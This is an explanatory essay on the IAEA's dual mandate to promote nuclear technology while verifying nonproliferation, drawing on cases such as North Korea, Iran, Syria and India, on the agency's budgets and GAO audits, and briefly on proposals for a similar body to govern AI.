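# Promoting a Technology While Policing It: Dual Mandates in International Bodies, from the IAEA to AI

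## What is a dual mandate, and why might the two jobs conflict?

A dual mandate is a legal duty on one body both to promote a technology's benefits and to prevent its dangerous use. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation that helps countries use nuclear science and also checks that they are not making weapons with it. Its Director General, Rafael Mariano Grossi, calls this "a dual mission to promote and to control the atom" in *IAEA safeguards for international peace and security*. Promotion means widening access to a technology, for example through training, equipment, advice, funding or supply. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the agency verifies that nobody has used nuclear material or facilities to make weapons. Their aim is nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability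 from spreading to more states or groups.

The IAEA was both promoting nuclear technology in North Korea and policing it. From 1987 to 1994, the agency spent about $396,000 on two projects to help the country look for uranium, with the stated purpose of producing nuclear power. It supplied a considerable amount of exploration equipment, along with a microcomputer and software to process the data, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* (1997), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

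In May 1992, while this work was going on, North Korea gave the agency its first declaration of nuclear material and plants. The agency's own analysis did not match the declaration and, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, suggested that the country had undeclared plutonium. The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the Director General invoked a special inspection, which the country's safeguards agreement allowed, and North Korea refused that too. On 1 April 1993 the Board of Governors, the agency's decision-making body of 35 member states, found North Korea in non-compliance, and the IAEA referred the case to the UN Security Council.

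The prospecting aid continued after that finding. The Director General had assured congressional representatives that he had suspended aid to North Korea, but a year after the finding the US ambassador in Vienna wrote to him about several projects that were still running or had only just begun. The aid stopped when North Korea left the agency in June 1994. These events don't show that the equipment helped anyone towards a bomb, and the dispute was over plutonium, which is several industrial steps away from a survey for ore. But for more than a year the same board of governments was responsible both for helping a country find uranium and for declaring that it had broken its safeguards agreement.

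Iran's history follows a similar pattern over a longer period. The IAEA's *Project Schedules for 1991-92* (1990) put the agency's spending on uranium exploration in Iran at $541,504 by September 1990 and added a project on extracting uranium from the ore. In early 2014, IAEA inspectors visited an Iranian uranium mine at Gchine under a deal described in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. The dispute over inspection has since become much worse. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that Iran has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Iran has also refused them a first look at an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared last year, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report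 says* (2026). In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

### Why one technology serves power stations and bombs

The difficulty starts with the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. Natural uranium can't be used in a bomb or in most power reactors, because only about 7 in every 1,000 atoms are uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need a few per cent uranium-235, and a bomb needs about 90 per cent. Enrichment raises that share, and a country that can enrich uranium for reactor fuel has the basic machinery to enrich it further.

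Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is also needed to make fuel for a power programme, as a rough count of atoms shows. Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium and removes only uranium-238. To reach 3.67 per cent uranium-235, the ceiling that a 2015 agreement set for Iran, it has to remove about 809 atoms, leaving 191. It then removes another 179 to reach 60 per cent, and about 4 more to reach 90 per cent. The count exaggerates how much of the work comes early, because real plants lose some uranium-235 and the effort is not strictly proportional to the atoms removed. Before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

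Plutonium offers another route to a weapon. Inside a running reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium from the spent fuel, and a country can then use it in new fuel or in a weapon. In 1993 the IAEA told the Security Council that North Korea's 1992 declaration had listed a nearly complete reprocessing plant as a "Radiochemical Laboratory". The type of reactor matters too. In 2006 Iran asked the agency to help with a heavy-water reactor near Arak, which it said would make medical isotopes. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009) reports that the United States and other members objected because the reactor could also produce plutonium for weapons, and the agency turned the request down.

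Nuclear training also gives people knowledge that cameras and seals cannot monitor. A chemist who has handled spent fuel, or an engineer who has run a reactor, has skills that a weapons programme could use. In 2009, GAO found that about 1,600 people a year were taking up IAEA fellowships to study abroad, and that the agency did not systematically track whether they were still in peaceful work after they went home.

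Much nuclear science has little to do with any of this. IAEA projects have fought tsetse flies and bred better wheat. One project in Iran even reduced proliferation risk by helping to convert a research reactor from highly enriched to low-enriched fuel. "Nuclear assistance" covers such varied work that arguments about whether it is dangerous can go wrong by treating it as one thing.

### The agency and the treaty

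The IAEA and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) share the work of nuclear control and are easy to confuse. The IAEA dates from 1957, while the treaty dates from 1968 and took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, most states agree not to acquire nuclear weapons, accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use, and keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The IAEA checks whether states comply with the obligation the treaty creates.

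Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a government declares its nuclear material and activities, and the agency verifies the declaration. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider information and access, which matters most for finding what a state has not declared. Grossi's figures from 2021 and 2022 include a core of about 275 inspectors, more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and about 27,900 seals verified in a year. The inspectors cannot punish anyone, but if the Board finds a breach, it can go to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

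The agency promotes peaceful nuclear uses mainly through its technical cooperation (TC) programme, which gives member states equipment, training and expert help. In 2007 TC disbursed over $93 million to 122 countries and territories. Hibbs (2017), in *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?*, explains that TC rests on the agency's founding statute, whereas safeguards rest on treaty obligations. India, Israel and Pakistan are therefore eligible for assistance as IAEA members even though they never joined the NPT, and together they received about $24.6 million from 1997 to 2007.

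### Reasons for joining the jobs

The most common argument for a dual mandate is that help with the peaceful technology compensates countries for renouncing weapons and letting inspectors in. A State Department document that GAO quoted in 1997 called support for technical cooperation the "price tag" for safeguards. Representatives of Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Pakistan and South Africa told GAO that their countries took part in the IAEA mainly because it gave them access to assistance. A US official in Vienna thought that several members, including India and Pakistan, would probably leave if the assistance shrank severely. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares international security agreements in several fields, also treats such benefits as an incentive to take part.

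Aid can restrain a recipient only if the giver can stop providing it. Revocability is the share of a benefit that the giver can withdraw after a breach, and it varies a great deal. A giver can cancel next year's grant but can't take back a geologist's training. The IAEA's exchange of aid for restraint is also much looser than a contract. In 2007, 17 states and territories with no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force received about $6.7 million in assistance, and 62 with no Additional Protocol in force received about $43.2 million. If aid does encourage restraint, its effect is more diffuse and harder to measure than a signature from each recipient, perhaps a general willingness to keep the system going.

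Assistance may also bring inspectors and information into a country. For example, Iran described its own programme in the 1990 project documents asking for help, so the Board learnt that eight people were working on uranium ore processing and that a pilot plant with a capacity of 1 to 3 tonnes of ore a day would soon start up. Since 1979, the Board has also required recipients to sign an agreement that the project is peaceful and to accept safeguards on it. Hibbs notes that a few states gave up assistance on principle because of this requirement.

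The agency can learn only a limited amount from an application, because the state writes it and is unlikely to mention a secret plant. The agency also has to pass what it learns from one department to another. Its TC officials told GAO in 1997 that they consulted the Department of Safeguards on projects that might involve sensitive transfers, but Safeguards officials said they did not systematically review all projects.

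The remaining argument is about legitimacy, the belief among those subject to a body that it has the right to make and enforce its rules, as distinct from fear or payment. A body that provides assistance as well as enforcing rules may win that belief more easily, especially among states without the technology, meaning those that cannot produce it at an advanced level and depend on others for access. The representatives of India, Pakistan and South Africa came close to saying so in 1997, when they warned that without assistance the IAEA would become merely an international "policing" organisation. In a similar spirit, the head of the TC programme told GAO that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in it.

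Such remarks are hard to interpret, because someone who thinks a body that only polices would be unfair might use exactly the same words as someone who wants the grants to continue. The difference matters for stability, the condition in which members keep paying, complying and staying because it suits them better than leaving or cheating. Grants alone can produce stability, but presumably only while they last. A member that also thinks the rules are legitimate might tolerate a year of smaller grants.

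### Ways the jobs might conflict

The most serious worry is spillover, meaning that peaceful assistance also makes a dangerous use easier. The IAEA tries to limit this by restricting the subjects it helps with. Its Director General told GAO that the agency would not assist with enrichment or reprocessing, and US officials thought that the vast majority of projects, in fields like medicine and agriculture, raised no concern. The argument is therefore mostly about whether assistance builds general nuclear skills that a weapons programme could use. For 1995 to 1999 the agency budgeted about $1.3 million for three projects connected with Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr, and much of the work was training regulators and preparing for accidents. A former director of the CIA told the US Senate in 1997 that running the plant would give Iranians substantial expertise relevant to weapons. Whether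 a course in reactor safety counts as spillover depends on how far a weapons programme is held back by a lack of skilled people, rather than by a lack of material, money or a decision to proceed.

Another worry is that a promoter will inspect leniently. The agency has a stake in the reputation of nuclear technology and in good relations with the governments that host its projects, and the Board that judges compliance also approves the aid. In 2008 the agency was investigating claims that Syria had built an undeclared reactor while Syria was asking for help with a feasibility study for a nuclear power plant. The Director General said it would be inappropriate to block the project before the agency had verified the claims. Several countries, including the United States, said that approving it would be "wholly inappropriate" while Syria was not fully cooperating. The Board approved it, and the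 United States did not try to stop it after receiving assurances of close monitoring. The agency's conduct can be read as a promoter protecting a client or as an inspectorate declining to punish a state on an unproven charge.

Members may also fight over money and priorities. Major donors told GAO that safeguards were the IAEA's most important function, while most developing countries thought assistance was just as important. Hibbs describes an understanding between the two groups that the aid fund would grow along with safeguards funding. But by his figures, the safeguards budget rose from $1.2 million in 1970 to about $100 million in 1994, while the aid fund rose from about $5 million to about $50 million, so the fund went from roughly four times the safeguards budget to half of it. Contributions to the fund are voluntary, which also causes resentment. For 1996, 72 of the 124 members paid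 nothing, and 57 of those still received assistance.

Critics of dual mandates often move from one of these complaints to another, but each needs its own evidence. Evidence of spillover comes from what recipients later did with the help they got, while evidence of leniency comes from how inspectors and the Board treated countries that were receiving aid. The struggle over priority shows up in budgets, votes and threats to leave. The North Korean case shows why the complaints need to be kept separate. The agency that paid for the prospecting also caught the discrepancy over plutonium, which is evidence against leniency in that instance but doesn't show whether spillover occurred.

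These problems also need different remedies. Moving inspection into a separate organisation might end leniency, but the same countries would still receive the same equipment and training. Limiting aid to medicine and farming would reduce spillover, but it would also make the aid offered in return for restraint less attractive to a government that wants power stations.

The question has returned with artificial intelligence. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and UN Secretary-General António Guterres have both proposed an agency akin to the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023) reject that model in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, while Law and Ho (2023) directly examine the pairing of promotion and control in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* In September 2026, Norway and Finland proposed an international body to oversee the most capable systems. More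 than 20 other countries backed the proposal, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. The Norwegian prime minister compared the body to the IAEA, and his office stressed that gaps between countries in access to AI's benefits should not widen, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

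## How did the IAEA get both jobs, and how does it run them?

### From international ownership to Atoms for Peace

The idea of giving one body both jobs is older than the IAEA. In March 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson published a plan for atomic energy written by a board of consultants under David Lilienthal. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have put an international authority in charge of the world's uranium and every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries would have kept only work the consultants considered safe, such as research with small reactors and the medical use of radioactive isotopes.

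The consultants had considered a simpler scheme, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check, but they didn't believe it would work. Rival countries would all be running dangerous plants, and inspectors would have to work out what each country meant to do. The consultants also doubted that able scientists would want to do nothing but look for violations. An authority that did research and ran plants could recruit such people and keep up with the technology. Unlike the later bargain over aid, this 1946 argument for joining the two jobs was that promotion would make the inspectors competent.

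The United States proposed a modified version to the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested their own bombs, and it was hard to imagine any country handing over its nuclear plants.

In his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear stockpiles put some of their uranium and bomb material into a common store. A new agency would guard the store and distribute the material for use in farming, medicine and electricity. He hoped this would also shrink the arsenals, since material used in reactors would not be available for bombs. That would have required contributions that were large compared with what the weapons plants were making, and no government agreed to contribute on that scale.

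Diplomats took almost three years to turn the speech into the IAEA's Statute. Fischer, who took part in the negotiations, records in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) that 81 nations approved the Statute unanimously in October 1956. It took effect in July 1957, but he writes that by 1958 the political climate had changed so much that the agency could not begin some of its main tasks.

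The bank remains in Article IX of the IAEA's Statute, but deposits are voluntary. Members "may" offer nuclear material in whatever quantities they think advisable, and they may keep it in their own stores until the agency asks for it. Donors cannot choose which project receives it, because the Board decides. The agency must also spread its own stocks so that no country or region holds a large concentration. In practice, countries that supplied reactors and fuel mostly dealt with their customers directly.

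### What the Statute requires

Article II of the IAEA's Statute sets out the agency's two jobs in two sentences. The agency must seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that "assistance provided by it or at its ..." is not used to further any military purpose. Its original policing job was limited to this assistance, and Article II gives it no general duty to stop countries building bombs.

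Article III lists seven functions. Four are plainly promotional:

- helping with research and practical uses, including as a go-between for members
- providing materials, services and equipment, with due consideration for "under-developed areas"
- fostering the exchange of information
- encouraging the exchange and training of scientists

The agency also sets safety standards and may acquire plant and equipment for its own work. Its remaining function, safeguards, is broader than in Article II. The agency applies safeguards to whatever it has supplied, and can also apply them to a deal between countries at the parties' request, or to any of a state's own nuclear activities at that state's request. Most of the inspection system was later based on that last provision. Article III also forbids the agency to attach political, economic or military conditions to its help if they are incompatible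 with the Statute, which has made officials wary of refusing anyone.

Articles XI and XII describe how the two jobs meet in a single project. A government that wants help explains the purpose and extent of the project, and the agency may send someone to examine it. If the Board approves, the government signs an agreement that it will not use the help for any military purpose and that safeguards will apply. Article XII then gives the agency considerable rights:

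- It can examine the design of reactors and other specialised equipment.
- It can require operating records and progress reports.
- It can approve the method of reprocessing, and require the country to deposit any plutonium beyond what its peaceful work needs.
- It can send inspectors with "access at all times to all places and data" that the Statute requires it to safeguard.

But the agency has these rights only "to the extent relevant to the project or arrangement". A country could therefore have one reactor open to inspectors at any hour and another next door that they had no right to enter. When the agency was founded, some developing countries complained that the controls would fall on the countries that needed help and not on the suppliers.

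### How safeguards outgrew assistance

Fischer calls these safeguards clearly inadequate to deter the spread of weapons, because they mainly covered individual plants or fuel supplies. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and governments began to look for a commitment that covered a whole country. Latin American states agreed on one for their region in the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, and the NPT followed in 1968.

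Article III of the NPT requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The treaty defines a state without nuclear weapons as one that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The article also forbids any party to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to such a state unless safeguards will cover the material. It requires inspectors to avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development.

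Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they respect the treaty's ban on weapons. Parties have a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those in a position to help must cooperate in developing peaceful uses further. The article does not list permitted technologies, so governments still argue about whether the right extends to enrichment.

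Article III of the treaty names the IAEA as the inspector. The duty to share in Article IV falls on the parties, who may work through international organisations but don't have to. The treaty therefore gave the agency no new promotional duty, although GAO notes that the agency's technical cooperation programme helps to put Article IV into effect. The agency could take on the inspections without amending its Statute, which already allowed it to apply safeguards to a state's own activities at that state's request. A state makes that request when it signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

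After that, most of what the inspectors checked had never come from the agency, and inspection became only loosely tied to assistance. A country that has joined the treaty must accept inspectors even if it wants no assistance, while a country outside the treaty can receive assistance with safeguards on particular items only. Some treaty members also received assistance without a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. Thirteen of the states that did so in 2007 had been in the NPT for longer than the 18 months that GAO gives as the time limit for such an agreement, most of them for over ten years. Several, such as Chad and Sierra Leone, had little nuclear activity to inspect, so the lapse probably mattered more as a precedent than as a danger.

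In 1991 inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT member under safeguards, and this led to the Additional Protocol. Fischer sees a wider pattern in which countries with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance when all was well and gave it a larger role after violations or accidents.

### Who decides and who pays

Each of the agency's 180 members has a vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. The Conference approves the budget and the appointment of the Director General, and it can suspend a member. The Board of Governors holds most of the power. Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board picks the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member in any region that the ten leave out. The General Conference elects another 22 members by region. Countries with large nuclear industries can therefore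 count on a seat, but the 13 members chosen by the outgoing Board are too few to form a majority of the 35. The Board decides most matters by simple majority and the size of the budget by a two-thirds majority.

The Director General works under the Board's control and runs six departments. Safeguards and Technical Cooperation are separate departments, and the other four cover nuclear energy, nuclear sciences and applications, safety and security, and management. Technical Cooperation, the aid department, is organised mainly by region and borrows technical officers from the specialist departments for its projects. The agency therefore already separates promotion from inspection to some extent, although both departments answer to the same Director General and Board.

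A deputy director general heads each department. The Statute has no formula for sharing out these posts, but it requires the agency to put competence and integrity first when it recruits, and then to consider members' contributions and a wide geographical spread. In practice the posts have gone to nationals of both large powers and smaller states. In 2022 the deputy for technical cooperation was Chinese, the deputy for nuclear energy Russian, the deputy for management American and the deputy for safeguards Italian. Staff must not take instructions from any government, but a government may well care more about an agency in which one of its nationals runs a department.

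The two jobs also have different sources of money under the Statute. Members must share the costs of administration and safeguards on a scale based on the UN's. The drafters expected charges to recipients to cover equipment and services for projects, with voluntary contributions making up the rest, but voluntary contributions became the main source. Each member now has a target share of the Technical Cooperation Fund, which it may choose not to pay. At the time of GAO's 2009 audit, the US target was 25 per cent, and many of the poorest countries had targets below 1 per cent.

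The plan for 2026 comes from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The assessed column in this table shows the operational budget that members must pay for. The unfunded column covers work the agency wants to do but has no assessed money for, so it depends on donors.

| Programme, 2026 (€ million) | Assessed | Expected TC funds | Unfunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and nuclear science | 47.7 | 19.3 | 22.9 |
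| Nuclear techniques for development and environment | 48.5 | 75.0 | 23.8 |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | 34.1 | 61.3 |
| Nuclear verification | 171.4 | 0 | 40.2 |
| Policy, management and administration | 94.6 | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Total, with rounding | 436.1 | 129.1 | 159.4 |

The IAEA has more money for promotion than for verification, about €222 million against €171 million. The promotion figure includes technical cooperation funds, the cost of managing them, and the two scientific programmes that mostly serve peaceful uses. Both figures exclude safety, which belongs to neither job. Management of technical cooperation alone takes only 7 per cent of the assessed operational budget, compared with 39 per cent for verification.

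Only about 5 per cent of the technical cooperation money expected in 2026 is for nuclear power, while about 27 per cent is for human health. GAO's figures for 2007 were 3.6 and 28.3 per cent, although the categories may not match exactly.

Inspection depends on donors more than the formal division suggests, since €40.2 million of verification work has no assessed funding. According to the G77 (2026), a group of developing countries that negotiates together, voluntary contributions made up 34.7 per cent of the agency's revenue in 2025, and relying on them too much could harm the agency's independence. A donor that pays for a particular activity can presumably also stop paying for it.

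The G77 complains that demand for aid has outrun the money. The Board approves some projects before a donor has agreed to fund them. In 2025 these projects came to about €59 million, equivalent to nearly 60 per cent of the Technical Cooperation Fund's budget (G77, 2025). The Board has called several times for the fund to grow in proportion to the regular budget, but the G77 (2025) complained that it had not kept pace. The fund's target for 2027 is €98 million (G77, 2026).

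Assessed contributions aren't fully dependable either. According to an EU statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, members still owed €124.2 million of that year's assessed contributions, more than the entire target for the aid fund. Members also held the 2026 and 2027 budgets at the 2025 figure, with no allowance for inflation, which cut about €51 million from the agency's proposal for the two years. Both jobs are short of money, though only the aid programme relies on voluntary payments by design.

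### How a project gets approved

A TC project takes more than a year to reach the Board. Iran's 2006 request for help with the heavy-water reactor near Arak illustrates the process because it got through most of the stages. The stages come from GAO, and the dates assume Iran kept to the usual calendar.

Governments began submitting project concepts in September 2005, and agency officials screened them that autumn. Governments then developed the concepts into proposals until March 2006. At this stage, a project officer from the aid department normally works with a technical officer from a specialist department and a liaison officer in the country. By July the Secretariat, the agency's staff under the Director General, had to decide which proposals to back. Members discussed them in September, during the General Conference. In November the proposals went to a committee of the Board and then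 to the Board itself, whose approval covers the whole life of a project, usually three to four years.

Iran titled its proposal "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor", a title that does not suggest plutonium. The Secretariat approved it for funding, and the project failed only when it reached the Board.

A check for proliferation risk should have come well before that. Since 2004 the Safeguards Department has reviewed TC proposals and the agency's purchases for projects already running. This was a change from the 1990s, when its officials did not look at every project. But the agency keeps the results confidential, even from its members, and it would not tell GAO how many proposals had raised concern. The Arak proposal got past the Secretariat two years after these reviews started. Outsiders cannot know whether the reviewers missed the problem, whether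 they raised it and lost the argument, or whether the Secretariat thought that refusing Iran was a decision for governments.

Individual members can review proposals themselves if they have the experts and the information. From 1998 to 2006, the US Department of Energy and its laboratories reviewed 1,565 TC proposals, but for 1,519 of them, or 97 per cent, they had only the title. They flagged 43 as carrying some potential risk or needing more information, including proposals for help with power and research reactors, the handling of nuclear fuel, and industrial materials testing. The IAEA approved at least 34 of the 43. Four others failed, including Arak, and GAO did not establish what happened to the remaining five. A flag was a reason to ask questions, so approving a flagged proposal was not necessarily a mistake.

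The IAEA now starts planning its programmes earlier. In a February 2026 note, it asked members to send their first outlines for the 2028–2029 programme by 31 May 2026, about 19 months before the programme begins. The longer lead time would help outside reviewers only if they can see the outlines.

### What the agency will not help with

The agency has avoided helping countries enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel since the late 1970s, when suppliers had become more cautious after India's 1974 nuclear test. This is a policy that the Statute does not require. Article XII includes rules for reprocessing within agency projects because the drafters expected it to happen.

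The rules that GAO described in 2009 list four "sensitive technological areas": enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water production, and the handling of plutonium and fuel containing it. The agency applies safeguards to any material, equipment or facilities it provides in these areas. The rules therefore place conditions on such assistance but do not ban it, though the Director General went further in the 1990s by giving an assurance that the agency would not help with enrichment or reprocessing.

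Officials from the US Energy Department and its laboratories thought the list was too short, because a country that learns to design and run an ordinary power reactor learns things that would help it build one for making plutonium. They also worried about hot cells, which are shielded chambers for handling highly radioactive material. Technicians use them to prepare isotopes that hospitals need, but a weapons programme could use them too, depending on specifications that the proposals often left out. Uranium exploration and mining are not on the sensitive list either, and the IAEA still plans to support both in 2026–2027.

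### The American audits

Because the United States pays the largest share of the aid fund, Congress has had its auditors, the GAO, review how the agency spends it. In 2009 the GAO found that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the US government then listed as sponsors of terrorism, had received $55.7 million from 1997 to 2007 through 111 approved projects. Iran received $15.6 million, Syria $14.5 million, Cuba $13.7 million and Sudan $11.9 million. The average was about $1.3 million per country per year, for work ranging from treating diseases and improving crops to assisting nuclear power. Pakistan, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, received more than any of the four, $17.3 million.

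GAO suggested that Congress could require the State Department to withhold the share of its contribution that corresponded to aid for these four countries, as the law already required for certain projects in Cuba. The State Department strongly opposed this. It argued that money in the fund is not earmarked, so withholding some would not stop any particular project, and that paying in full helps maintain political support for the agency, including for safeguards. It also said nobody had shown that any TC project in these countries had contributed to a weapons programme.

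GAO answered that the department could not be confident of that when its reviewers had seen so little. This seems right, since the US reviewers had mostly seen titles. But the IAEA had also restricted GAO's access to its internal reviews, so there was little evidence for either an accusation or an acquittal.

The audit also contained ten recommendations to the State Department, eight of which depended on changes at the IAEA. In a 2011 follow-up, GAO reported progress on seven. Members had received descriptions of proposals five weeks before the November meetings, instead of the usual two. But a US Energy Department official said that the descriptions had not become significantly more useful, and the department still generally thought them insufficient for judging risk. The agency had cut the number of fields in which it offers help from 140 to 30 and told members that it would support no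 more than eight active projects per country. It had also started a system for keeping in touch with former fellows, who could choose whether to report what they were doing.

GAO eventually closed eight of the ten recommendations as implemented, though it used the word fairly generously. One of the eight called for criteria for ending aid to rich countries. The agency adopted none, but it talked informally with some governments, and a few gave up certain kinds of help. Another covered the sharing of information about proposals and of the agency's internal proliferation reviews. By the time GAO closed it, State officials said they were getting more information about proposals and getting it sooner, but GAO did not report that the agency had begun to share the reviews.

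The two changes that failed would have reduced aid to members that didn't pay their share and required applicants to assess the commercial prospects of their projects. State Department officials thought the Board was unlikely to accept the first because it would conflict with members' right to assistance. Congress did not enact the withholding rule either, although lawmakers introduced bills in both houses in 2011. The changes that went through were mostly administrative, and the IAEA still had no general rule for refusing a country because of its conduct.

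### What happens to aid after a breach

The IAEA's Statute lets the Board withdraw aid from a country that breaks the rules. Under Article XII, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board agrees, it calls on the country to correct the violation at once and reports the case to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the country fails to act within a reasonable time, the Board may withdraw some or all of its assistance and ask for materials and equipment back. If the Board recommends it, the General Conference can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote.

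The Board must report a breach, but it can choose whether to cut aid. The drafters wrote this procedure for countries with agency projects. Safeguards agreements under the NPT also use it, even though the Board cannot cut aid to a country that receives none. Article 19 of Iran's agreement, for example, lets the Board use the measures in Article XII, where they apply, if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons.

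Iran did have projects when the Board found it in breach in September 2005, but GAO reports that restrictions on them began only in February 2007, 17 months later. They were prompted by a Security Council resolution of December 2006, which limited technical cooperation with Iran to food, agriculture, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes, with an exception for work connected with light-water reactors, the type at Bushehr. IAEA officials told GAO that the Secretariat had no power to limit a country's aid on its own, even after the Board had found a violation.

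News reports from March 2007 said the restrictions affected 22 of 55 projects, though GAO gives no figure. GAO's payment records suggest a smaller cut in funding, since Iran still received about $1.0 million in 2007, compared with an average of $1.4 million a year from 1997 to 2007. Some of the 2007 money probably covered earlier commitments, so one year's payments can't show how severe the restrictions were. The IAEA also approved 12 Iranian fellows and scientific visitors in 2007.

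The IAEA (2026) uses the same procedure again in a Board document on Iran's failure to remedy its non-compliance. It invokes Article 19 because it cannot verify that Iran has not diverted nuclear material, and it calls on Iran to provide complete information. Earlier training gives the Board little leverage over Iran because it cannot be taken back.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Fuel is easier to withhold than knowledge because a reactor uses it up and needs more. A country that can rely on buying fuel also has less reason to build an enrichment plant, which could later serve a weapons programme. The IAEA's fuel bank follows this reasoning. The Board approved it in December 2010, and by the end of 2019 suppliers had filled it with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill the core of one large power reactor. The bank is at a metallurgical plant in the Kazakh city of Oskemen.

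The money came from voluntary contributions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million with the backing of the investor Warren Buffett, and the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan provided most of the rest.

A country can buy from the bank at the market price if its normal supply has broken down and it can't find another supplier. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force and no unresolved safeguards case before the Board. These conditions are stricter than those for an ordinary TC project, which is sensible because the bank's uranium contains up to 4.95 per cent uranium-235, so most of the work of enriching it for a bomb is already done.

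The bank's customers do not have to give up enrichment, because many developing countries would have seen such a condition as an attack on their rights under Article IV. The bank can therefore weaken only one argument for a national enrichment plant, the fear of losing supplies. It has little to offer a government that wants the plant for prestige or as a step towards a weapon. No country drew on the bank in its first years. An emergency reserve may work without being used, so this doesn't show that the bank has failed, but it leaves very little evidence that the bank has changed any government's plans.

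## Does peaceful assistance help states build weapons?

India used peaceful nuclear assistance to produce the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, so such assistance can help a state build a bomb. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Few countries have ever started a weapons programme, and "assistance" can mean anything from a scholarship to a plant for separating plutonium.

### Routes from assistance to a bomb

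Peaceful assistance can help a state build weapons most directly by providing material and infrastructure, because the reactors and fuel plants of a peaceful programme can also produce material for a bomb. The political scientist Nicholas Miller notes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that even the light-water reactors in most power stations make plutonium usable in weapons, though reactors that use graphite or heavy water are better suited to this.

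Assistance also passes on hands-on knowledge, though usually less than one would expect from the amount the giver spends. In *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, Hymans (2011) cites research on technology transfer that found people learn much of a technical skill only by practising it, and suppliers often can't or won't pass it on. He also cites a history of Soviet help to China's bomb project in the 1950s, which found that Soviet technicians withheld so much that their help mattered less than many accounts claim. The recipient may also be too badly organised to do more with a foreign plant than run it.

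A country with a nuclear programme deals regularly with foreign firms, and its officials learn who sells what. Some researchers worry that suppliers competing for these customers will relax their export standards. Industry employees can also steal secrets, as the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan did while working for a Dutch employer in the 1970s. His theft was not a case of assistance, and Hymans thinks the employer could have stopped him early by following its own security rules.

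A peaceful programme can also provide political cover by giving a government an innocent reason to buy sensitive equipment. In the 1970s, suppliers proposed to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller reports that the public justification each time was a nuclear energy programme. In all five cases, the United States at least partly succeeded in stopping the sale or tightening the safeguards. But a buyer in the NPT could point to its right to peaceful technology under Article IV, which made the sale awkward to refuse.

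Finally, a nuclear establishment may start to want a bomb for its own reasons, such as a bigger budget or more prestige. These routes have different consequences. If assistance makes a bomb cheaper, more countries should try to build one and more should succeed. A nuclear lobby should mainly increase the number that try, while political cover should mainly help governments that have already decided to build one. Studies of who starts a weapons programme and studies of who finishes one can therefore reach different answers and both be right.

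### India's test and Pakistan's bomb

In 1956 Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the deal did not provide for international inspections. The reactor started up in 1960 at Trombay, near Bombay. It ran on natural uranium and was well suited to making plutonium. Indian engineers then built a reprocessing plant at Trombay, using a chemical process that the United States had already made public. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the reactor.

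The Indian government called its nuclear test a peaceful explosion and denied that it had broken its promise of peaceful use. Canada disagreed and cut off its nuclear aid, but it could not revoke the help it had already given. India still had the reactor, the plutonium and the people who knew how to use them. Other suppliers responded by agreeing on common export rules.

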